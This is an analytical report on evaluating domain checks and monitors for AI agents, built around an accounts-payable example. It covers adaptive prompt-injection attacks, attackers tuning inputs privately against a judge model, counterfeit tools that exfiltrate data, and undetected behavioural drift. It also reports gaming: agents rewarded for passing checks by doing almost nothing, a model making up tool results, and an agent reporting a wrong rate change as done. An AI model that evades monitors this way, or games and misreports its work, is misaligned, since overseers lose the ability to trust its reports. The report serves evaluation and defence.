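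The bound holds only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the test. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks web requests that users have no right to make. The system blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, and *BACGUARD* gives an upper bound of 0.22% on its false-alarm rate. (The formula above gives 0.17%, but there are several ways to calculate such bounds.) A traffic generator produced these requests, so the bound applies to the generator's traffic. In another test, an automated browser reached parts of the websites that the synthetic data had left out.

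The cases also have to be independent. Fan and colleagues report no false alarms in 599 cases and an upper bound of 0.6% on the false-alarm rate, but those cases were variations on only 49 sets of instructions. If all the variations on one set tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 49 cases than 599, and the bound would be about 6%. The same problem could arise if an engineer made 300 test memos by rewording 30.

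Real out-of-domain cases are also hard to find. If 1% of memos are out of domain, someone has to label about 30,000 memos to collect 300 out-of-domain ones. Anthropic had 10,000 real tool calls for measuring false alarms, but only the 52 real actions for measuring misses. Those 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so any that nobody noticed are missing.

Developers often fill the gap with synthetic cases. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them, a third of its miss rate on real actions. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the difference doesn't measure how much easier synthetic cases are. But a company with only the synthetic set would have reported the lower miss rate.

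A model-graded check adds variation of its own. When Yang and colleagues put the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's checker three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so a single run could have given a miss rate of 42% or 67%. A test of such a check should therefore run each case several times and report the extra runs as repeats, not as new cases, since three runs on 100 memos still test only 100 different memos.

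### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of an agent's 10,000 outputs are out of domain, and the check catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| In domain | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or 32%, are real. The 2% applies to a group 99 times larger than the one that the 95% applies to. If π is the share of outputs that are out of domain, c the share of those that the check catches and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

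πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

On a test set that is half in domain and half out, the same check would look far better, because 98% of its alarms would be real. Chua and colleagues reported that 99% of their topic classifier's flags were correct, but if their test pairs were evenly split, that figure would drop to about 50% for a chatbot that received one off-topic request in a hundred.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful. The check in the table is 98% accurate, but a check that passed everything would be 99% accurate.

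The office can catch more bad outputs if it accepts more false alarms. Anthropic's classifier has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that reviews whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary traffic. Both stages together missed 17% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. If 100 of 10,000 outputs were bad, the first stage would catch about 93 of them and raise about 840 false alarms, while the full classifier would catch 83 and raise about 40. Each false alarm interrupts an agent at work, so Anthropic's choice of the full classifier makes sense. An accountant who checks the log at the end of the month might accept about 800 more false alarms to catch ten more bad outputs.

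A check can score well on either its miss rate or its false-alarm rate and still do nothing useful, so tests should report both. Codex's checker, for example, blocked few authorised actions, but it also blocked hardly any out-of-scope ones. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, none of the three coding agents' checkers blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly different rate from authorised ones, at least when the requests did not state the scope.

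### Tests near the boundary

Random cases are mostly easy, so a test also needs cases chosen for their difficulty. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, which reads an agent's declared capabilities and generates three kinds of request. A weather agent that offers only current conditions might receive a request for the weather in Paris (in scope), a request to schedule a meeting (out of scope), and a question about how much snow Boston had last winter (a near-miss, because it's about weather but not current conditions).

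AgentTrust evaluates both the reply and the trace. A language model scores the reply from 0 to 1. AgentTrust then halves the score if the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, and sets it to zero if the agent used an undeclared tool. The trace matters most when an agent calls an undeclared tool and then politely refuses an out-of-scope request, because the reply alone would get a high score.

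Red Hat found that violations cluster at near-misses, although it gives no figures. It also warns that the judge may share the agent's blind spots, and AgentTrust covers only single exchanges. AgentTrust tests the agent, but the same kinds of request can supply traces for testing a check. In accounts payable, useful near-misses would include:

- a draft of 5,000.00 euros and another of 5,000.01
- a payee who joined the supplier register an hour after the draft
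- a memo about the right supplier's previous invoice
- a memo that mentions another invoice only to explain a correction.

*DEPUTYBENCH* uses pairs of tasks that have the same text but different authorisation. The initial inputs match byte for byte in 140 of its 142 pairs, so a check that reads only this text and always gives the same answer to the same input can get at most 2 pairs fully right. Guessing would get a quarter of the matching pairs right. A check that does much better than guessing must be using evidence about authorisation. The accounts-payable office could build such a pair from the 1,900-euro draft by including the supplier on the register in one version and leaving it out in the other.

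### Generating tests from an ontology

Tuan and Sanyal asked whether a structured description of an industry and its regulations helps a language model write better tests for agents in that industry. They compared four sets of instructions in finance, insurance and healthcare, using American and Vietnamese rules. Each set of instructions produced 15 batches of 30 test scenarios. They scored the scenarios against 125 legal requirements from primary sources and 25 faults they had planted in agents' instructions.

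| What the model received | Requirements covered | Faults a scenario should reveal | Faults revealed when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Invented user personas and categories of scenario | 33.1% | 57% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48.3% | 55% | 40% |

The ontology clearly beat the personas on coverage, but its lead over the other two methods could have been due to chance once Tuan and Sanyal corrected for the number of comparisons. It was no better at finding faults and had the lowest rates in this experiment. A scenario can mention a regulation without being hard enough to expose an agent that gets it wrong. The results also depend on grading by a single language model, and no person calibrated that grading.

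Two parts of the method are still useful for a domain check. First, Tuan and Sanyal generate cases just above and below every numerical limit, an easy way to get near-misses. Second, they guard against circularity, because tests written from a specification tend to cover only what its writer thought of. They withheld 30% of the ontology's regulatory constraints from the model that wrote the scenarios, and took the scoring checklist from the law itself. Similarly, the office could ask a clerk who has never seen the six formal lines to describe ten things the agent must not do. If the check passes one of them, the specification probably has a gap.

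### What adversarial tests can't bound

The 3/n formula assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker breaks this assumption by picking whichever case works. Suppose a check fails on a kind of memo that makes up one in a million. It would almost certainly pass a random test of 300 memos, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could defeat it every time.

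Adversarial test cases are the attacks that particular testers thought of with the time and knowledge of the check they had, not a random sample of attacks. If 95% of them fail, it doesn't follow that about 95% of the next attacker's attempts will fail. A successful attack, however, proves that the check has a weakness. For failed attacks, the most informative thing to report is how much effort the testers put in.

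Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, tested how well classifiers that label prompts as mathematics, code or general text can classify disguised prompts. A language model rewrote 500 mathematics problems to look like coding tasks, though people could still recognise the mathematics. The easiest of the three levels of disguise changed the vocabulary, the next changed the structure, and the hardest changed the whole genre, for example by presenting a problem as a bug report.

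| Classifier | Vocabulary | Structure | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5-Nano, a smaller model | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| Small trained classifier | 12% | 0.4% | 0% |
| NormStat, which needs no training | 92% | 81% | 0% |

The last two rows use the internal activations of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. The trained classifier had labelled 87% of the same problems correctly before the disguise, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown little sign of the problem. Chen and colleagues think the classifier had learned to associate coding vocabulary with code. NormStat, which uses only the overall size of the activations, was harder to fool with vocabulary but much worse at fine distinctions such as telling programming languages apart.

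The experiment used users' prompts, not agents' outputs. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may do better. The disguises were also fixed in advance, and the model that wrote them got no feedback on which ones had worked.

### Attackers who learn from the check

An adaptive attacker tries an attack, sees whether the defence stops it, and revises it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two defences against attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. One stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks but failed in about one episode in three once the attacker could adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Some of the defences with the best results on fixed attacks let up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeed.

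Rules enforced outside the language model may withstand adaptive attacks better than defences inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, the permission system that uses a logic solver. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. In earlier work, adaptive attacks had raised success rates against defences inside the model from near zero to over 90%. The Progent test used only one hand-written attack template, so a more persistent attacker might do better. Progent also made the agents complete fewer tasks, with the share falling from 56.3% to 28.5% in one set of office tasks.

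This matters for auditability, because an outsider who can recompute a verdict can also practise evading it. Publishing the code for the 5,000-euro cap barely helps an attacker, since the only way to pass is to keep the logged drafts under 5,000 euros. But an attacker who has the judge's model, instructions and thresholds can try thousands of memos in private and submit one that passes. The office could give the full judge only to its auditor, but it should still assume that a determined attacker has a similar model to practise on.

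A perfect score in an adversarial test may also have little to do with the check. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against recent Claude models in auto mode, and Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But the average success rate against its latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%. The agents resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the check had almost nothing to catch. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model and weren't adapted to the ones under test. To measure the check, a tester needs traces in which the agent has left its domain, even if someone has to write them by hand.

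### Damaging the records on purpose

One way to get such traces is to corrupt a genuine record. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) did this in *EnvOS*, which tests agents in software that changes while they work, such as a booking site where an appointment moves to another clinic. Its evaluator decides whether an episode was valid and whether the agent succeeded. To test the evaluator, the researchers altered stored episodes, for instance by changing the recorded time of an event, and mixed them with intact ones.

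Kadu and colleagues report a sealed challenge of 28 cases. A separate model with access to the project's code wrote the cases, and the AI agents that had built the evaluator never saw them. Each part of the evaluator ran once, with no repairs afterwards. The part that scores outcomes gave the expected answer in all 28 cases. The part that re-derives whether an episode was valid gave it in 24, and a replay of the original evaluator in only 10. Reporting only the outcome scoring would have hidden the other failures.

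They then ran two more challenges. In one, a model specified the cases after seeing only excerpts of the rules and the format of the records, and the team implemented them. The evaluator caught 24 of 26 corruptions, gave no verdict on the other two, and accepted all 10 intact records. In the other, a different company's model designed the cases and wrote the code to generate them, which the team ran without reading. The evaluator caught 25 of 39 corruptions, counted 12 as clean, and rejected 3 of 16 intact records.

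The worse result came from the challenge whose cases the team had influenced least, as one would expect if builders tend to test for faults they have already thought of. But Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in that challenge, so some of the apparent failures may be labelling errors. They kept the original scores and listed the disputes alongside them. This was sensible, because removing the disputed cases afterwards would have let the builders choose which cases counted.

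The same method would suit the accounts-payable check. An outsider could take a clean month of records and delete a supplier lookup, move a draft ahead of its lookup, or split one payment into two. The outsider would seal the expected verdicts before the office runs the check once. Missed corruptions, missing verdicts and rejected clean records need separate counts, because counting "indeterminate" as a successful detection would overstate what the check can detect.

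### When stored tests fit two opposite futures

Even a well-designed test on stored cases can't establish how the check or the agent will perform in the future. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) shows this with pairs of simulated deployments. In one pair, an agent proposes a new rule about who may use a sensitive service. The rule passes every stored test, and the record available at the time of approval is identical in both deployments. The rule stays safe in one deployment, but in the other, different people start using the service and the rule harms a small group of them.

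Suppose a verifier uses only that record. It approves the update with probability p, holds it back with probability q, and abstains with probability r. Since the record is the same, these probabilities are the same in both futures. Approving is wrong in the harmful future and holding back is wrong in the safe one, so the two error rates are p and q. They add up to 1 − r, which means that

max(p, q) ≥ (1 − r) / 2

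A verifier that abstains 20% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two futures. Li and colleagues made a similar argument about the alias, but in that case the missing fact already existed when the check ran. Here the fact may not exist until after the approval, so better logging at the time wouldn't help.

Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs and ran nine offline decision rules on them. Every rule had to make the same decisions in both halves of each pair, and did, because the benchmark accepts only pairs with matching records. The result confirms that no hidden clue leaked into the records, but it doesn't measure how often such pairs occur in real deployments.

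Fresh outcomes can separate the two futures. Behera and Payal's monitor collects reports of harm after the update, separately for each group of users. It approves the update only if the upper bound on the harm rate is at or below a threshold for every group, and holds it back if any group's lower bound is above the threshold. Otherwise its answer is "cannot determine". For a group with n outcomes, the bounds lie this far on either side of the observed rate:

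√( ln(2/αₙ) / 2n ), with αₙ = α / (G n(n + 1))

G is the number of groups and α is the total error probability allowed for the monitor. The shrinking αₙ lets people check the results as often as they like without invalidating the bounds, but it requires more data. With one group and α = 5%, the margin is about 9 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and still more than 3 after 10,000.

With up to 20,000 attempted observations, the monitor met the target for correct decisions in all 272 pairs. A harder experiment varied how rare the affected group was, how close its harm rate was to the 15% threshold and how many outcomes were missing. The monitor met the target within 20,000 observations in only 4 of the 18 combinations. The guarantee also assumes that outcomes are independent, that harm rates stay stable and that missing reports are unrelated to harm. The last assumption is doubtful if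 people harmed by an update are more likely to stop using the service.

The accounts-payable office could get fresh outcome data by labelling a random sample of new memos every month. The sample has to include memos that the check passed, because reviewing only flagged memos can reveal false alarms but not misses. If 1% of memos are out of domain and the judge catches none of them, 1% of passed memos will be out of domain. A random sample of 300 passed memos would then contain no out-of-domain memos only about 5% of the time. Finding none in such a sample is therefore decent evidence that the judge catches something, but it can't show whether the judge catches 70% or 95% of them.

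### When a test result expires

Tuan and Sanyal propose a signed certificate that ties test results to the agent's code, model version and ontology version, and lapses if any of these changes. They haven't tested this design requirement in practice, but the principle is sound. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the model behind a checker could greatly change its error rates. With one common procedure and the original requests, miss rates ranged from 29% to 87% across ten model settings. A newer or stronger model wasn't reliably better. When they gave Codex's checker a stronger model from the same developer, it missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77.

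Results can go out of date within days. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with its automatic reviewer, a competing system. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer a week before the results appeared, which could change the figure.

Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, and many changes don't matter. Fan and colleagues give the example of changing a version number, which is harmless in a comment but important if the agent is instructed to install that version. Software that raised an alert whenever such a value changed had a false-alarm rate of 40%. Their system, SkillGuard, first works out which values the instructions depend on. It raised no false alarms in the 599 cases, but even with the best model they tried, it caught only 76% of the known changes that mattered. An office that retested only when such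 a tool raised an alert would sometimes rely on results that no longer held.

For the accounts-payable check, it's more practical to ask which part of the evidence a change affects.

| Change | What the office has to redo | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| The cap rises from 5,000 to 10,000 euros | Labels for cases that involve the cap, and the near-misses | The stored traces and the memo tests |
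| The payment tool's log format changes | Tests of extraction, from raw logs onward | Proofs about the rule code |
| The agent gets a new model | Memo tests on new memos, and the estimate of how many are out of domain | Proofs about the rule code |
| The judge gets a new model, new instructions or new thresholds | All error rates for the judge | The labelled memos, if nobody used them to tune the new judge |

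When the agent switches to a new model, the judge's old error rates may no longer apply. They were measured on the old agent's memos, and the new model may write longer memos or make different mistakes. The switch is easy to overlook because the check itself hasn't changed.

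## What does a pass say about the quality of the work?

Suppose the accounts-payable check has done well in every test and returns "in domain" for the whole of May. The head of finance can be fairly confident that the agent kept to its job, but doesn't know whether it drafted the right payments.

### Why membership does not imply correctness

A furniture supplier sends an invoice for 3,200 euros. The agent swaps two digits and drafts a payment of 2,300 euros. The draft is in domain because it names the invoice, the matching purchase order and a registered payee, and stays under the 5,000-euro cap, but it underpays the supplier by 900 euros.

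A pass guarantees correct work only if every output that the specification admits for the task is correct. The cap admits every amount from 0.01 to 5,000.00 euros, which is 500,000 different amounts, and the company owes only one of them. People write specifications to leave the agent some choice, and the choices usually include mistakes. A specification could admit several answers that are all correct, for instance if they differ only in formatting.

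The parties can narrow the gap by adding rules. A rule that the draft must equal the invoice total would catch the swapped digits, but it would also flag a legitimate early-payment discount and pass a draft for twelve chairs when only eight arrived. Catching the missing chairs takes another rule and access to delivery records. Such rules are worth adding wherever the data exist, because each one turns part of the quality question into a membership question.

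Memos are harder to specify this way. Suppose the agent fills in the heading "Invoice 2041, supplier 118" and leaves the rest blank. That is still one memo, under 150 words, about the invoice. A topic judge should pass it, because the judge only has to decide what the memo is about. The parties could require a line on discrepancies, but an agent can write "Discrepancies: none" without looking for any.

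Designers of systems that restrict agents generally accept this limit. Racioppi writes that Mandato, his system of signed permissions, "bounds authority, not competence". Similarly, a power of attorney lets someone sign a contract on another person's behalf but doesn't make the contract a good one. *RevGuard* (2026), which describes contracts for document editing, concedes that limits on what an agent may write cannot guarantee the factual quality of a permitted edit. Sterling's theorem about Agentic Redux guarantees only that the approved invariants hold, not that the payments are right.

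Domain and quality can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Good work | Bad work |
|---|---|---|
| In domain | The agent drafts 3,200 euros and explains a price change in the memo | The agent drafts 2,300 euros for the same invoice |
| Out of domain | The agent opens the warehouse's delivery records, finds that four chairs are missing and reports this in the memo | The agent opens the payroll folder and copies salaries into the memo |

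The agent that opened the delivery records may have saved the company money, but the check should still flag it. If a good result excused a breach, the agent would in effect be setting its own limits. The head of finance can respond by adding delivery records to the specification.

### Evidence that permitted work can be poor

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage language models do to documents they are asked to edit. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every editing task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one accounting task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by expense type, then, in a new session, merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so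 the researchers needed no answer key. A program for each field compared the recovered document with the original, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as 200 grams written as 0.2 kilograms.

After ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, the three best of the 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content. The average across all the models was 50%. A model would reproduce a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points in a single round. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Counting ledger entries would reveal a deletion but not a changed amount.

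The models were following their instructions, with the files they were given. A domain check that tested only whether the files and tools were permitted would have passed these edits, including the ones that ruined the ledger.

The 25% figure is a poor estimate of the damage in ordinary office work. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* explained that the benchmark is a stress test and doesn't measure whether a task succeeded or a user was satisfied. It added that production systems can reduce such errors with verification steps and specialised tools. In the original study, four GPT models scored an average of 6 points lower when given basic tools for files and code, but this was a simple set-up. Python code was also damaged much less than most documents. The models are now several generations old, and scores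 in the GPT family had already risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

Newer agents still make mistakes within permitted work. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) gave three commercial agents 170 tasks that involved changing spreadsheets, slides and documents without disturbing the rest of the file. On the 50 hardest tasks, the agents delivered valid files 92% to 100% of the time, but no delivery met its full contract. The scoring is strict, since one failed check fails the whole task, and the automatic checks may reject legitimate alternatives. No human reviewers have independently judged the outputs. With partial credit, Codex, running a GPT-6 model, averaged 51 out of 100.

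Individual cases from the medium tasks are more informative. According to its operator's notes, one agent put the correct value in a cell but replaced the AVERAGE formula with a fixed number, so the cell won't update when the data change. The same agent changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but dropped the condition that the invoice be compliant. Both edits were in the right part of the right file.

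An agent can even verify that it stayed within bounds while making a serious mistake. In a test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user pasted in a line claiming that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88, and asked the agent to have the file changed. The company's records listed 0.92 as the approved rate for the period. GPT-5.6 Sol had a second agent make the change. It then ran a small domain check, correctly verifying that nothing else in the file had changed, and told the user that the rate was now up to date.

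### When a correct output hides a breach

Good work doesn't show that an agent stayed in its domain, either. In a mild example from Wu and Wu, Codex made every requested change correctly on the 50 easiest tasks, but in eight spreadsheets it also made a hidden worksheet visible.

*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more dangerous version, starting from a real incident. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a tool for removing personal information from text. Someone then uploaded a copy to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The copy had the same description and function, but it included added software that stole information.

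In the experiment, an agent chose one of three similar programs to complete an ordinary task, such as removing personal details from a document or transcribing speech. All three returned the same correct result, but one of them, the counterfeit, also did something the task's contract forbade, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. The agent could read each program's code before running it. An automatic test checked the result, and a separate log recorded what the program did.

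In the original 180 trials, every result was correct, but the agent ran the counterfeit in 27. All 27 came from the 60 trials that listed the counterfeit first, and in all 27 the agent had looked at only one program before choosing. Telling agents to compare all three programs reduced the count from 27 to zero in a matched set of 60 trials. Across five kinds of task and 20 models, agents ran the counterfeit in 167 of 1,500 trials, and all 167 returned a correct result. The agents succeeded in 94.1% of trials, but only 83.0% of trials were both successful and free of forbidden effects.

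Some models avoided the counterfeit because they had a good alternative. Seven models never chose it in the three-program test but ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only program available. Every main trial contained a counterfeit, so the rates don't show how often agents meet one in practice.

Xu and colleagues also prove that no test of the output alone can solve this problem. The argument is the same as for the coding agent's alias. A safe run and a compromised run can have the same request, input and output, so an evaluator that sees only those can't tell them apart. Here, the record of what the program did contains the missing evidence.

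The equivalent for the accounts-payable agent would be an invoice reader that extracts every amount correctly but also sends a copy of each invoice to a stranger. The payments would be correct, and the breach would show up only in a system-level log.

### Drifting without breaking a rule

An agent's behaviour can also change a great deal over many permitted actions. Fernandez (2026) argues in *From Admission to Invariants* that the rule alarm cannot reveal such a change.

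Fernandez writes A₀ for the set of traces that fit what people approved when they admitted the agent. Whether a trace belongs to A₀ can depend on its overall pattern, such as how often the agent uses risky tools. The alarm g(τ) is 1 if the trace τ breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. He assumes "local observability", meaning the alarm depends only on whether individual actions break fixed rules, not on the overall pattern.

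1. Take a trace τ₁ that fits the approved pattern and breaks no rule.
2. Take another trace, τ₂, that contains only permitted actions but in such different proportions that it falls outside A₀.
3. The alarm is 0 for both traces, so any procedure that sees only the alarm is wrong about one of them.

Fernandez takes such a pair from a simulation. In the early segment, 72% of the agent's calls went to two low-risk tools and 20% to two moderately risky ones. In the later segment, the shares were 26% and 70%. No rule fired in either segment. An agent can move from one mix to the other in small steps, getting further from the approved pattern without triggering a rule.

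The result is narrower than Fernandez presents it. Step 2 works only if the approved behaviour includes something the rules leave out, and his stated conditions don't guarantee this, since they require only that A₀ contain some traces and exclude others. If the parties approved exactly the behaviour that obeys the rules, the alarm identifies A₀ perfectly. The theorem also applies to the alarm, not the log, and a program can easily compute from the log how often the agent used each tool. Fernandez says every practical enforcement system he knows of satisfies local observability, but monitors such as ContrAgent keep running totals over a whole trace.

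His remedy is to store a snapshot of the agent's early behaviour and never update it. A score combines the change in the mix of tools, the average risk of the tools used, and the change in how far the agent passes work on to other agents. In three simulations, this score crossed its threshold between 80 and 208 steps after the drift began. A fixed snapshot has an advantage over comparing the agent with its recent past, because a baseline that keeps updating gradually shifts to include the drift.

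The experiments are weak evidence about real agents. The rules could not have fired in the simulations, because the simulated agent had no forbidden tools to choose from and never came near the limit on delegating work. A later test used a real agent framework, but a program chose the tools according to preset probabilities, without a language model. The tests therefore show that the score responds to planted changes, but not how often it would flag harmless ones.

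Many changes that move an agent away from its snapshot are harmless. At the end of the year, the accounts-payable agent might receive more disputed invoices and look up more purchase orders. A better model might consult the supplier register twice before each draft, and the office would probably welcome the extra check. But an agent that has swapped digits since its first day could match its snapshot exactly.

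A drift score is best used to decide when to look more closely. An agent whose memos shrink from 90 words in January to nine in June still obeys the specification, but someone should read a few of the memos. If the parties care about a particular pattern, they can make it a rule, such as requiring a minimum share of drafts to follow a fresh supplier lookup. An offline check can then compute that share from the log.

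### Do cheap checks carry any signal about quality?

Careless agents probably break more rules. If good work therefore passes more often than bad work, a pass is some evidence of good work, but it may add very little. The share of passes that reflect good work is calculated in the same way as the share of alarms that are real.

Suppose that 90% of drafts are right, and that 99% of the right drafts and 95% of the wrong ones pass. Among the drafts that pass, 90.4% are right, so a pass raises confidence by less than half a percentage point. Among those that fail, only 64% are right. When most bad work passes, a failure is much more informative than a pass.

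Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that makes no calls to a language model and takes about 7 microseconds per trace. It withholds an agent's answer after a second tool error or badly formed tool call, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor reduced the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%.

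Most of this reduction came from answering less often. The monitor withheld 33.5% of the answers. Withholding the same share at random would have cut errors from 55.8% to 37.1% of tasks (0.665 × 55.8), so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing which answers to withhold.

Even those 4 points depend on a bad measure of correctness. The benchmark's reference answers were mostly descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and the scoring program looked for a few of their words in the agent's answer, so an answer containing "weather" could count as correct whatever temperature it gave. Gurram built a stricter validator, which compares the agent's tool calls and reported values with what the right calls would have returned. The validator could check 475 tasks, and without the monitor the agent got 70% of them wrong. The monitor withheld answers on 186 of these tasks.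 A random choice of 186 would have included about 130 that the agent got wrong without the monitor, but the monitor's choice included only 100. Some of the shortfall may be variation between runs, but the result doesn't support the idea that the monitor picks out wrong answers. Gurram withdrew his earlier claims for the monitor.

Another of his experiments tests almost directly whether valid actions are correct. He replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, for example Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. A check on the format of the call can't catch this, because Manchester is a valid city. The monitor's rule about errors fired on 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the unaltered ones.

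These models were older, and the set-up provoked many badly formed calls, so the error rates don't apply to current agents. A lightweight check may well be useful elsewhere, but its owner should compare it with random withholding, using reliable labels, before treating a pass as evidence of quality.

### When the score becomes a target

Any evidence of quality that a pass provides may disappear once passes are rewarded. Suppose a company trains its agent with a reward for every trace that passes, or pays a vendor for every passing invoice. The drafts of 3,200 and 2,300 euros earn the same reward, so the agent or vendor has no incentive to get the amount right. If careful work takes longer, the reward encourages careless work that stays within the rules.

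Doing almost nothing is often the safest way to pass. The accounts-payable specification permits payments but doesn't require any. An agent that opened each invoice, drafted nothing and wrote "Invoice 2041 received" would satisfy all six lines.

The studies above contain similar loopholes. Laban and colleagues warn that a model trained on their round-trip score could learn to leave the document unedited, since that preserves it perfectly. When Wu and Wu ran the checks for their 50 hardest tasks on unchanged files, the files scored 100 out of 100 for preservation and zero for the requested changes. In Gurram's earlier analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly ever ran a tool and made up results in about half of its runs, yet it seemed to reject 95% of the planted wrong arguments.

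Training can also make a check less informative. Rewarding passes makes both good and bad work more likely to pass, and once every draft passes, a pass is no evidence that a draft is right. For the memos, training against the judge's verdicts would teach the agent to write whatever the judge accepts, including its mistaken acceptances. The miss rate measured in earlier tests would then no longer apply, even if nobody meant to deceive the judge.

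A better arrangement is to make staying in the domain a condition of payment and reward quality separately. The company could refuse to pay for out-of-domain work and base the rest of the fee on the quality of a random sample of invoices, which it chooses after the work is finished. Laban and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding a model jointly for following the instruction and preserving the content.

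### What can certify quality?

Three methods can support a claim about quality, each under different assumptions.

| Method | What it can establish | Main assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests | A piece of work meets stated requirements | The expected answers are right, and the requirements cover what the client cares about | Writing tests for each kind of task |
| Sampled expert review | An upper limit on the share of bad work in a period | The sample is random, and the reviewers have enough evidence to judge it | Experts' time |
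| Conformal certificate | How often a system's most frequent answer is acceptable | New tasks resemble the labelled ones | Labelled tasks, and several runs of every task |

An acceptance test for accounts payable could recompute what the company owes from the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, and compare it with the draft. Once written, the test can run on every invoice. Getting the expected answers right is difficult. Gurram's validator needed a separate parser for each of 38 kinds of question, and he found that the sequence of tool calls the benchmark stored as correct contradicted the question in 360 of 945 verifiable tasks. Wu and Wu acknowledge that strict tests can also reject good work that takes an unexpected form.

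Expert review can cover things that are hard to test, such as whether a memo is useful. If a clerk needs ten minutes per invoice, reviewing 300 takes 50 hours, and finding no errors would put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. But reviewers need the right evidence. In Gurram's study, three people labelled 100 traces and agreed closely with one another. Their majority label disagreed with the validator on 18 traces. Gurram compared these with the correct tool results and found that the validator was right on 16, the people were right on none, and two were ambiguous. The people had seen only the task descriptions, so they had accepted some plausible results from agents that had never run a tool.

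Replacing the experts with a language model is risky. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, found that a model acting as judge in a single call approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers it was given.

Mouzouni's own method needs labelled tasks but no access to the model's internals. Suppose the office has 99 old invoices for which a clerk has worked out the correct payment.

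1. Ask the system for the amount ten times per invoice, and rank its different answers from most to least frequent.
2. Give each invoice a score s, which is the position of the correct answer in that ranking. An invoice has a score of 1 if the most frequent answer is right.
3. Count the invoices with a score of 1 and divide by n + 1, where n is the number of labelled invoices. If there are 94, the "reliability level" is 94/100, or 94%.
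4. For a guarantee with error probability α, put the scores in order and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This score is the number of top answers to keep for a new invoice.

With α = 10%, k is 90. The 90th lowest score is 1, so the system only has to return its most frequent answer. With α = 4%, k is 96. If the 96th lowest score is 2, the system has to return its top two answers.

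The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old invoices and the new one is equally likely. The new invoice's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions, so it is among the k lowest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds however bad the system is, because a bad system just needs longer lists of answers. Sometimes none of the ten answers is right, so Mouzouni adds a final place to each ranking for "none of these". The exact guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − α, the list either contains an acceptable answer or carries this warning.

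The warning can be uninformative. If the threshold is 2, every invoice on which all ten answers agree also gets the warning, because "none of these" is then second in the ranking. The guarantee is an average over invoices, so it can't show that any particular payment is right. The reliability level is an estimate that is too high almost half the time. For 94 correct out of 99, a 95% lower bound is just under 90%.

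Mouzouni tested the method on single questions, such as school mathematics problems, and found reliability levels from 66.5% to 96.8%. The method fits agents less well. The office would have to run the accounts-payable agent ten times per invoice in a copy of the payment system and use the most frequent answer, because the certificate doesn't cover a single run's result. Exchangeability would fail if the company took on a new kind of supplier, or if a fraudster designed invoices to confuse the agent.

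### The wording of an honest certificate

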